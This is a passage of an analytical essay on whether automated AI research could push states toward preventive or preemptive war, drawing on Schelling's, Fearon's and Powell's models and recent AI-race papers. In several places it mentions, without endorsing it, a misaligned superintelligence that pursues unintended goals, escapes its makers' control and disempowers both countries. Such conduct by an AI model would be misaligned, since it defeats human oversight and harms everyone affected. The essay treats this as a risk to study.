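# Automated AI research and the fear that a rival will gain a sudden decisive advantage

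## First strikes, preventive war and automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. If the systems become good enough at this, each generation could help build a better one. A state whose AI developers are slightly ahead might then pull far ahead of its rival within months. Some analysts worry that this prospect would give the rival a reason to attack while it still could.

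Much of the vocabulary for this worry comes from the nuclear strategy of the Cold War, when American and Soviet planners feared that some weapons gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Strategists call a capability destabilizing if it raises each side's incentive to strike first, and stabilizing if it lowers that incentive. This is separate from how many people a weapon can kill, so a deadlier weapon is sometimes more stabilizing.

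### Counterforce and the second strike

Counterforce is the ability to destroy an opponent's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, before the opponent can use them. The textbook case is an attack on long-range missiles in silos, which are underground concrete shafts built to withstand a nearby nuclear blast. Suppose that two countries have 100 such missiles each, that every missile carries one warhead, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. An attacker that fires all 100 missiles can then expect to destroy about 50 silos. It would have no missiles left while its opponent still had about 50, so neither country has a good reason to strike first.

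If each missile carries ten warheads instead, 20 missiles carry 200 warheads, which is enough for all 100 silos, and the attacker keeps 80 missiles in reserve. The two forces are still equal, but whoever fires first now wins. Each missile is also a better target, because two incoming warheads can destroy ten. Even a government that did not want war would know that its missiles could be gone half an hour after an enemy launch, so it would have a motive to fire on a doubtful warning. This is use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to act now because the means of acting will soon be gone or useless.

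The technology that made this possible, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), arrived in the late 1960s. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, examined the case that most alarmed American planners, a Soviet strike on the 1,000 silos that held Minuteman missiles. They calculated that one Soviet warhead would have a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo. Two would have an 86 percent chance, since the probability that both fail is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14 percent. These figures assume that no attacking missile breaks down. With a more realistic reliability of 75 percent, the two-warhead figure drops to 72 percent. In the example above, 28 missiles with 280 warheads would then survive, enough for a large retaliatory strike.

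An attacker also faces errors that affect many warheads in the same way, such as a misjudged wind over a whole field of silos, and these do not average out. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not reasonably count on destroying much more than half of the American land-based missiles, which were only a quarter of American strategic forces. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) estimates that through the 1970s Soviet missiles could have destroyed no more than about 20 percent of the Minuteman silos. It also argues that multiple warheads are useful for retaliation, because a country left with only a handful of missiles after an attack would much prefer each to carry ten warheads rather than one.

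The arithmetic therefore simplified how the weapons would perform, but it still shaped policy. American officials spoke of a "window of vulnerability" and used it to justify a new generation of missiles. Decades later the Obama administration decided to return to one warhead per land-based missile, arguing that this would weaken both sides' incentive to strike first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) counted 450 missiles in service at the time of the decision, some with as many as three warheads. MacDonald's *The End of MIRVs for U.S. ICBMs* (2014) reported the removal of the last extra warheads that June. CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs* argues for putting them back, partly so that the United States could destroy more of an enemy's weapons in a war, though it acknowledges the critics' point that missiles with several warheads are more tempting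 targets.

The remedy for counterforce is a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival. Missile submarines were his best hope, because a submarine that nobody can find could still fire after an enemy attack and so does not need to fire first. He thought the American navy had to search hard for ways to detect submarines, but that everyone should hope it failed. He also thought the United States might be better off if Soviet submarines were safe too, since a Soviet government with no fear of being disarmed would have less reason to attack early.

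The same reasoning can favour more weapons over fewer. Schelling imagined single-warhead missiles, each with an even chance of destroying its target, and a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. A higher limit on both sides' missiles therefore makes a successful first strike harder. This result does not hold when missiles carry multiple warheads, because 240 missiles with ten warheads each can deliver as many warheads as 2,400 single-warhead missiles.

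### The fear of being struck first

Counterforce gives a state something to gain by striking first, and a reason to fear that its opponent has made the same calculation. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of the book, examines whether such fears reinforce each other. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on without end. Either man may therefore shoot in self-defence, even though the other would have shot only for the same reason.

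Schelling built a small game to test whether this spiral could trap two perfectly rational players. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack on a passive opponent is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. As long as *h* is below 1, both sides prefer peace. He then added a known probability *P* that the other side will attack anyway, through madness, accident or a hidden preference for war. Restraint remains the better policy for both as long as *P* is below 1 − *h* on each side.

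If *h* = 0.5 and each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, restraint is worth 0.64 and attack 0.4, so both hold their fire. If the chance is 80 percent, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both shoot. The switch happens abruptly at a threshold. Below it, each side's fear of the other's fear makes no difference. Once the danger from even one side crosses it, the other side attacks in self-defence, the first side foresees this, and war is certain. Schelling could recover the gradual spiral he had started from only by changing the players to nervous people who are more likely to fire when frightened, or to governments that depend on unreliable warning systems.

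Counterforce weapons, which can disarm an opponent, raise *h*, the reward for surprise. Under this condition, peace can survive at *h* = 0.5 if the chance of irrational attack is below 50 percent, but at *h* = 0.9 only if it is below 10 percent. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, therefore argues that the two superpowers had a common interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, even though both had that advantage, and that this interest did not require them to trust each other.

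### Preemption and preventive attack

Preemption means striking because an attack or a decisive step by the other side seems imminent. A preventive attack aims to stop a longer-term shift in power when no attack is imminent. For example, a householder who shoots as a burglar raises a weapon is acting preemptively, while one who burns down a neighbour's workshop because the neighbour is learning to make guns is acting preventively.

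Preemptive and preventive motives call for different remedies. Better warning and quick communication can defuse a preemptive crisis, because each side may learn that the other was not going to attack. They do much less to reduce a preventive motive, because the state that fears decline may be right about the trend, and the rising state may sincerely mean no harm now but be unable to guarantee how it will act later. Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem.

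Writers on AI do not always distinguish preemptive war from preventive war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage uses "preemptive war" for military action to stop another state from achieving AI capabilities that would be an intolerable future threat. Most such action would be preventive in the sense just given, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) do call it preventive war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The confusion is partly understandable. Shifts in power between states have usually taken years or decades. If AI could cause one in months, a long-term trend and an imminent decisive step would start to look alike, and a government could go from responding to the first to responding to the second without noticing.

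### What automated AI research is

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that machines might design better machines to Alan Turing in 1951 and to the mathematician I. J. Good, who published his speculations about a first "ultraintelligent machine" in 1966. AI systems now routinely do some of this work at the companies that build them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Their share is lower when other research work is counted as well. AI systems completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work on their own, with only high-level human supervision, in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

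AI systems that are good at research create a feedback loop. A laboratory can run many copies of them at once, which enlarges its effective workforce, and this workforce then produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Improved software can be used in the research almost at once, whereas better chips have to wait for factories and manufacturing cycles that take years. Attention has therefore settled on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems compress years of AI progress into months or less by improving AI software, without needing more or better chips.

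The loop might not run this way. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more no matter how capable the staff are. Chan and colleagues use a number *r*, the returns to research effort, to compare the effect of a growing workforce with that of harder problems. After full automation, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady if it is 1, and slows if it is below 1.

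If progress sped up, it could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Strategists fear that the leading state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others and keep that position. Chan and colleagues think that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that this prospect could tempt rivals to act first. They also acknowledge that the spread of the technology could preserve existing checks on power, and that progress in areas where defenders have the advantage could make the world more stable.

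### Three windows

Automated AI research might give a state a reason to strike first in at least three different situations where waiting would leave it worse off. These situations affect different governments, and a policy that eases one may make another worse.

The trailing state can hack, sabotage or bomb the leading state's project while it depends on large, visible data centres and the leader's AI is not yet good enough to protect them. This interference window may shrink as the leader advances, and the trailing state's nuclear deterrent may also lose value. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would undo the secure second strike on which Schelling placed his hopes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI will not deliver a reliable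 disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, which can use decoys, move its forces at random and count on the attacker's inability to rehearse. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still set off an attack. Brundage worries that the strategic situation might change within weeks or months, and that a government could feel it had to strike on incomplete information.

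A leading state also faces pressure to act, because its advantage may fade as others catch up. During this period, which might be called the exploitation window, it is tempted to coerce its rival, disarm it or lock in a favourable settlement. Brundage expects other states to be not far behind by default, because the companies at the frontier cannot yet stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who believe that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The prospect of catching up quickly should reassure a trailing state, which can expect to recover without a war. But it also leaves the leader less time to use its advantage, and a trailing state that understands this has a new reason to fear the leader.

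During the exposure window, the leading state's own facilities may come under attack, which tempts it to hurry by skipping safety tests, scaling up before its defences are ready, or striking at whatever threatens the project. Schelling's category of "strike-first" weapons included both those designed to destroy enemy missiles and those too vulnerable to survive an attack, which their owner may lose by waiting. An unprotected data centre on which a country has staked its future resembles the second kind. Mueller's proposals to harden such facilities, conceal them and make them more resilient would reduce the pressure on the leader to hurry. But they would also narrow the interference window, and a trailing state might act before the protections were in place.

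The interference and exposure windows can reinforce each other. A trailing state that considers sabotage gives the leader a reason to hurry, which leaves the trailing state less time to think. The same dynamic appears in the example of the burglar on the stairs, but here it plays out over months rather than seconds.

### How far the likeness to counterforce goes

The two cases are most alike in their timing. In each, a state may hold something that will be worth less tomorrow, and may know that its rival is in a similar position. The missile debate also showed that a capability can cause alarm even if it does not work well. If planners still worried about a first strike when 28 out of 100 missiles would survive it, Fearon's doubts about AI may not reassure many governments either.

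In other respects the comparison with a first strike is loose, because automated research does not itself destroy any of the other side's missiles. For the trailing state to lose its deterrent, the research has to produce much more capable AI, that AI has to produce a weapon or a defence, and the leading state has to build it, deploy it and trust it. Each step can fail or take longer than feared. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who stress that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Cyber operations are the most likely exception, since they need little or no manufacturing.

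Uncertainty also plays a different role with AI than with nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, which stay in place, but AI is harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Bunn and Tsipis thought that uncertainty about a nuclear first strike favoured peace, because no one would risk a civilisation on an attack that might only partly work. A state trailing in AI would also doubt whether its attack would work, for example because the rival might keep copies of its models elsewhere, but it would have equally serious doubts about what would happen if it waited.

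The largest difference is that a first strike in the worked missile example destroys the weapons the other side would have used to retaliate, whereas a trailing state that bombs data centres leaves the leader's nuclear forces untouched. The attacker delays the leader for a period it cannot know in advance and remains exposed to retaliation. The missile example gives no reason to expect any state to find such an attack attractive, so a case for attacking early has to rest on the claim that waiting would be worse.

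## The argument that a trailing state would be pushed to strike early

A state that bombs a nuclear-armed rival's data centres takes an enormous risk for an uncertain delay. Most people who worry that a trailing state would strike anyway accept this, but they think waiting could look even worse to that state, because the leader may soon gain a permanent advantage and could then break any promise it makes now.

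### A lead that nobody can make up

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025).

Bostrom compares the leading project's head start over the next one with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes decades, a project six months behind stays close to the leader's level, and nobody dominates. If it takes a few weeks, the same six-month gap means the leader finishes before the second project starts. The leading state then has superintelligence while its rival does not, and can use its system to stop anyone else from catching up.

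The usual reason for expecting AI capabilities to rise quickly is the feedback loop in automated research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes what the leading group could do once the loop had given it a large enough lead. It could interfere with its rivals' AI work so that they could no longer catch up, then build an economic and industrial advantage and eventually a military one, perhaps with entirely new kinds of weapons.

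The most vivid version of the claim is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He drew a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligent researchers could compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thought, a lead of months might be enough. He expected such a lead to be decisive even against nuclear forces, for example because millions of mouse-sized drones could cross a border undetected and sabotage the missiles.

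Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the drones Aschenbrenner describes do not exist. He conceded that nobody knows the limits of the science or how much friction would slow it down. But a government on the losing side could still be pushed to strike early if it found his forecast believable, even if the forecast was wrong.

### The case for racing as a rival would read it

Aschenbrenner meant all this as a reason for the United States to race. As Rendall and colleagues point out, he seems to have assumed that it could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the premises of the case for racing and ask what a rival would do if it believed them too. The title refers to proposals for an American programme to build AGI or superintelligence, similar to the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs.

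The argument depends mainly on two premises. The first is that superintelligence would bring a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or step in before it became decisive. The second is that it would defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still threaten nuclear retaliation is not at anyone's mercy. Katzke and Futerman add that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They do not defend any of these claims, but argue that any reason for Washington to race is also a reason for Beijing and Moscow to stop it. Some advocates of an American lead have made the threat fairly explicit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

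A trailing state could try to stop a nuclear-armed leader's AI project with something short of a full nuclear attack, such as a cyberattack, a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, or at the extreme a few tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman agree that a full nuclear exchange would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the project succeed. But the attacker might reason that the leader also wants to avoid nuclear war and would probably limit its response. It would then be choosing between a risk of catastrophe now and permanent insecurity later. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options may make a strike more likely, because they seem less likely to provoke all-out retaliation. The strike also has to come before the leader has superintelligence, because if the rival could still deter the leader after that, the leader's advantage would not be decisive.

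People who make this argument also point to a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence because the players know what the exercise is about and don't have to live with the results.

On these premises, Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, if it could hide how close it was to superintelligence, or if China thought its own chances of winning were good enough that it did not need to fight. Hiding a project of this size looks hard, because its construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and hiring would reveal it. A rival that expects to win may well not attack, but only if the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

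They are too quick to dismiss the case of an inattentive rival on the ground that the United States would then have nobody to race against. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese government had yet to recognize the importance of AGI, and he wanted the United States to have a healthy lead by the time it did. A leader could be safe for some years while its rival was inattentive, but that safety could end suddenly, probably when the leader's progress became too striking to ignore.

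Protecting against espionage can give a trailing state more reason to strike early. If the rival can steal the leader's models, it can keep up without a war, but the leader then gains little by racing. Stopping the theft takes away the rival's peaceful way of keeping up and gives it more reason to use force. Strict security also tends to concentrate the work in a few guarded sites, which makes each of them a better target.

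### Why the two states might fail to make a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that roughly agree on who would win should both prefer some settlement to a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gave two main reasons why states sometimes fail to reach one. States hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, so each can misjudge what the other will accept. Even when neither side is hiding anything, a commitment problem can prevent a settlement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to the approach of superintelligence and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

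In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable in each period. The declining state is still fairly strong and could fight, so the rising state would like to buy it off and can offer generous terms now. Once the rising state has grown stronger, though, it will have no reason to stay generous, and no court or police force can make it. It will offer only enough to stop a weaker opponent from fighting. The declining state anticipates this, so it fights today if fighting is worth more than the most it could get today plus the poor terms it expects afterwards.

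The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two states are competing over something worth 1 in each period. Each period of delay reduces its present value by 10 percent, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. If the trailing state starts a war now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning the whole stream, and it loses 2 by fighting whether or not it wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the trailing state.

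Suppose that automated research will cut the trailing state's chance of winning to 5 percent by next period. A war then would be worth 0.5 − 2, or −1.5, to the trailing state. It would rather accept nothing than fight, so the leader can keep everything from then on. Even if the leader hands over the entire prize today, peace is worth only 1 to the trailing state, which does better by fighting now.

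If the trailing state's chance of winning falls only to 38 percent, a war next period would still be worth 3.8 − 2 = 1.8 to it, so the leader would have to leave it at least that much. That is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 today. Adding the 1 that the leader can hand over now gives 2.62. This is more than the 2 the trailing state would expect from fighting now, so a deal is possible.

The cost of war can also change whether the trailing state fights. Suppose it again faces a collapse to 5 percent, but war costs 3.5. Fighting now is worth 0.5 and peace can still offer 1, so the state stays at peace even though it is heading for the same weakness. Fear for survival can make war the better choice again. If living at the leader's mercy is worse than having nothing, and counts as −1 from next period on, peace is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, less than the 0.5 from fighting.

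| Situation | Chance of winning now | Chance next period | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden collapse, war costs 2 | 40% | 5% | 2 | 1 | War |
| Small decline, war costs 2 | 40% | 38% | 2 | 2.62 | Peace |
| Sudden collapse, war costs 3.5 | 40% | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |
| The same, with subjugation at −1 | 40% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | War |

The last row needs a qualification, because a state that loses a war may also end up at the leader's mercy. If defeat also brings a penalty of 1, fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and peace is narrowly better. The advantage of peace shrinks as a government's dread of subjugation grows. If the penalty is 3 in both cases, peace is worth −1.7 and fighting −1.3, because fighting leaves a 40 percent chance of escaping the subjugation that waiting makes certain.

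The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. With the cost of war set at 2, the trailing state does better by fighting if its chance of winning would otherwise fall to about 31 percent or lower in a single period. If its chance instead falls by two percentage points a period, it reaches the same 5 percent after 18 periods, but war is never the better choice because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms a little. A period here is the time it takes to negotiate a new settlement. For two great powers that could easily be a year or more, so a shift that automated research completed in a few months would fall within a single period.

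In the model, neither state is greedy, both know the odds and want to avoid the costs of war, and each knows this about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect an attack. It "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. A leader in AI could cause this fear just by being able to dictate terms on trade, borders or Taiwan, even if it planned no conquest. Sincere assurances about its present intentions would not remove the fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think preventive war is most plausible where the leader will not or cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

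Even a promise that the rival trusts might not be enough, because the leader could lose control of its own AI. IAPS argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American dominance. A trailing state could therefore fear both the leader's success and its failure, and either fear would give it less reason to wait.

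Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalizes Fearon's result. War follows when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. In the simplest case, war destroys a share *d* of the prize, and states that care a great deal about the future fight if the shift in the chance of winning exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy 10 percent of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 20 percent, the shift has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half, as a nuclear war might, no shift is large enough, which weighs against predicting a strike between two nuclear powers.

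Powell also lets the declining state make the offers. Suppose, in the illustration, that war would cost the leader 2 as well. Next period the leader could expect 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 from fighting, so it would accept 7.5 out of 10. A trailing state that could hold it to that figure would keep 2.5. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 to the trailing state, and the case for war disappears even with a fall to 5 percent. The argument for an early strike therefore also assumes that the leader will be able to dictate terms, which is plausible if it has superintelligence and its rival does not.

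Powell's rule also covers preemption. A state that negotiates when it could have attacked gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is a sudden loss of power. Suppose that each side would win 70 percent of the time if it struck first and 30 percent if it struck second. Fearon's condition then implies that no peaceful division of the prize is safe from attack if the combined harm of war to both sides would be worth less than 40 percent of the prize. The householder who fears a burglar's first shot and the government that fears the data centres its rival will have next year face the same kind of problem, because each is about to lose a position it could still use.

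Fearon thought that fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders in 1914 more willing to risk a war, but probably did not cause the war by itself. By his reasoning, a trailing state in AI would be most dangerous when it also misjudged its rival's resolve or strength, which is easy to do because nobody can count a rival's AI capabilities.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Even if racing invites an attack, the usual argument is that the leader has no choice but to race, because the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racers' view of AI in this form. If neither state races, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. A state that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing therefore scores higher whether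 the rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and each scores 2 instead of 3.

Katzke and Futerman think the right game is instead a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. In their example, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10 to the state and racing is worth 2. If the rival races, restraint is worth 0 and racing is worth 1. Very little trust would be enough with these payoffs, since a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine, or about 11 percent.

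Fear can still prevent the better outcome. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. Because the government considers these outcomes equally disastrous, it goes ahead, even though it would stop if it were sure that China would not build one.

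Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends mostly on what a state gains by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at one stage lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because a lone racer still scores 4. Katzke and Futerman give the lone racer only 2 because it too might be attacked, lose control of its AI, or see a few people at home use that AI to overthrow democratic government. The risk of a preventive strike therefore helps turn their race into a trust dilemma. A government that thinks its rival is too timid to strike and its own AI is easy to control will still see a prisoner's dilemma.

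Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble with a pure trust dilemma, since they could talk to each other. That is encouraging for the period before either state is far ahead, but less so once a lead has begun to grow, because a trailing state can then fully believe that the leader wants peace and still expect to dislike the terms. Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic promise can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. They put their hopes in verification, which would let each side see that the other was holding back.

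### When the pressure would be greatest

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage describes what a state might find intolerable in a rival's progress. The rival's AI might make the state's defences obsolete, make an overwhelming attack possible, or open such a gap in economic growth that the balance of power changed for good. In Fearon's model, a growth gap could justify a war even without a direct military threat, because it would set the terms of every later settlement.

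Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. He thinks the usual reasons for calm are weaker than they were in the Cold War, when the superpowers had years to work out the idea of mutual assured destruction, get their diplomats and officers talking, and agree on confidence-building measures. With AI, governments might reach a point of no return, or think they had, before anything similar was in place. Civilian and military AI are also hard to tell apart, which encourages each side to assume the worst.

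Rendall and colleagues start out more sceptical. They note that superintelligence is still theoretical, and that officials with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction and so be unlikely to start a war over it. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Even so, they think either country might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, just as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They consider this especially likely if the other side's leading AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

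The Cuban precedent supports only part of this. The Kennedy administration risked nuclear war, but it chose a naval blockade and a bargain over the air strike some advisers wanted. The point about evidence is stronger. Disbelief restrains a trailing state only while the leader's progress looks ordinary. Clear signs of an explosion would end that disbelief at about the time the expected loss of power was largest. In the illustration, it would be as if the trailing state learned overnight that its chance of winning in the next period was 5 percent, not 38. A long calm beforehand would therefore be a poor guide to what happened next.

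The fighting could also start with a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, rather than with a strike on a data centre. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to turn into a war. A government that was already close to fighting over the island and feared falling behind in AI would have two reasons to go to war.

### What has to be true for a strike to make sense

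The argument holds only if the leader's research accelerates and gives it power that its rivals cannot offset. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead would be enough. On an imaginary scale of AI capability, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a trailing state that stays reasonably close has no need to fight.

The trailing state also has to recognise the danger while it can still act. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, requires the same ability.

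A trailing state that strikes early has to count on a limited response. The one Katzke and Futerman describe trusts the leader to show restraint after an attack on its data centres, but not once the leader has superintelligence. These expectations are consistent because the trailing state's nuclear weapons give the leader a reason to hold back today, and superintelligence might make those weapons useless. The argument therefore depends on a deterrent that works well now and is about to stop working. It is weaker for a government that expects its deterrent to last, because waiting is much less dangerous, and for one that already doubts its deterrent, because striking is much more dangerous.

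The argument depends most on the strike's chance of success. In the first row of the table, the trailing state fights because it has a 40 percent chance of winning everything for good. If that chance were below 30 percent, it would do better to accept peace and the near-total loss of its position. Assuming a permanent win also probably overstates what bombing a data centre can achieve. Suppose instead that a successful strike only postpones the leader's breakthrough, and that the trailing state enjoys the whole prize in the meantime. A strike that costs 2 and is certain to succeed is then worthwhile only if it gains the trailing state at least three extra periods. If the strike has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, it must gain at least eight.

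Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that sabotage or a missile attack could halt work at a particular data centre almost instantly. But a national programme has more than one data centre, and its researchers would keep their knowledge. A government considering a strike would have to believe that it could hold the leader back for a long time, or that it could catch up during a short delay.

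## The argument that a preventive attack remains unlikely

A trailing state would strike early only if it expected to lose almost everything by waiting and believed that an attack could prevent the loss. Several specialists in war and nuclear strategy doubt that a government would believe both. Some think a lead in AI would threaten a nuclear power far less than advocates of an AI race suppose. Others stress that an attack might achieve little and could end very badly.

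### Four things a government would weigh

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what governments would do if progress towards AGI continued, leaving aside whether AGI is technically within reach. Their RAND working paper later became a finished report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) quotes the framework's four variables from the finished report.

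The likelihood of an attack depends partly on how large a shift in power the government expects. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and to last for whoever gets them first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a trailing state can expect time to catch up.

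The government also has to judge both how well each form of attack would work and how risky it would be, because low-risk attacks may be useless and effective ones may be disastrous. A hacker might set a laboratory back by a week at little risk, while a missile campaign might set it back by a year and start a nuclear war.

The remaining variable is whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Burdette and Demelash include the case where the rival never attacks but makes excessive demands once it is stronger. France also trails the United States in AI, but nobody expects it to attack American data centres, because the French government does not think American superiority would lead to war or extortion.

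All four factors must favor an attack before it makes sense. Even a huge shift in power gives a state no reason to launch a strike that would fail, or to strike a country that poses no threat. Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios in which the pressure to act might lead to force. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

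The comparison implies that the likelier attacker is a leader trying to preserve its monopoly against a rival about to catch up, rather than a trailing state trying to prevent a monopoly. The four variables may explain why. A government that already has AGI does not have to guess whether the technology works or what it is worth, and it may have better means of attack. The trailing state would have to act on a forecast and attack a stronger opponent with older weapons.

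This is little comfort to the trailing state, which has another reason to interfere before the monopoly exists. Whether one kind of attack is unlikely therefore depends partly on how likely governments think the other is.

The two findings stayed the same between the working paper and the finished report, but the wording changed. The working paper's summary refers to "preventive war", while the finished report's refers to "preventive military action" and "preventive attacks". The finished report also compares attacks to preserve a monopoly with attacks to prevent one, rather than comparing wars. The judgement that the probability is low still applies only to war. An attack need not start a war, so the finding does not show that data centres are safe from sabotage.

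In a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as preventive attacks, along with missile strikes. Defences can discourage an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, but Mueller notes that this works only if the attacker would have to spend or risk a lot. If an attempt requires almost no spending or risk, a government has little reason not to try, however poor the odds. Most of the arguments that a preventive attack is unlikely concern attacks that demand more of the attacker.

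In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash worry about leaders who believe that AGI will permanently shift the balance of power and leave them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them. If these leaders also believe that they can use force without setting off a general war that would destroy them anyway, they "might roll the iron dice". But Burdette and Demelash find that few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs at once. Nuclear weapons make the combination especially hard to hold, because they protect leading and trailing states from each other.

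### What a nuclear deterrent still protects

Much of the reasoning behind the fear of an early strike comes from Fearon's model of preventive war. But his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, argues that no form of AI, from today's systems to superintelligence, is likely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons.

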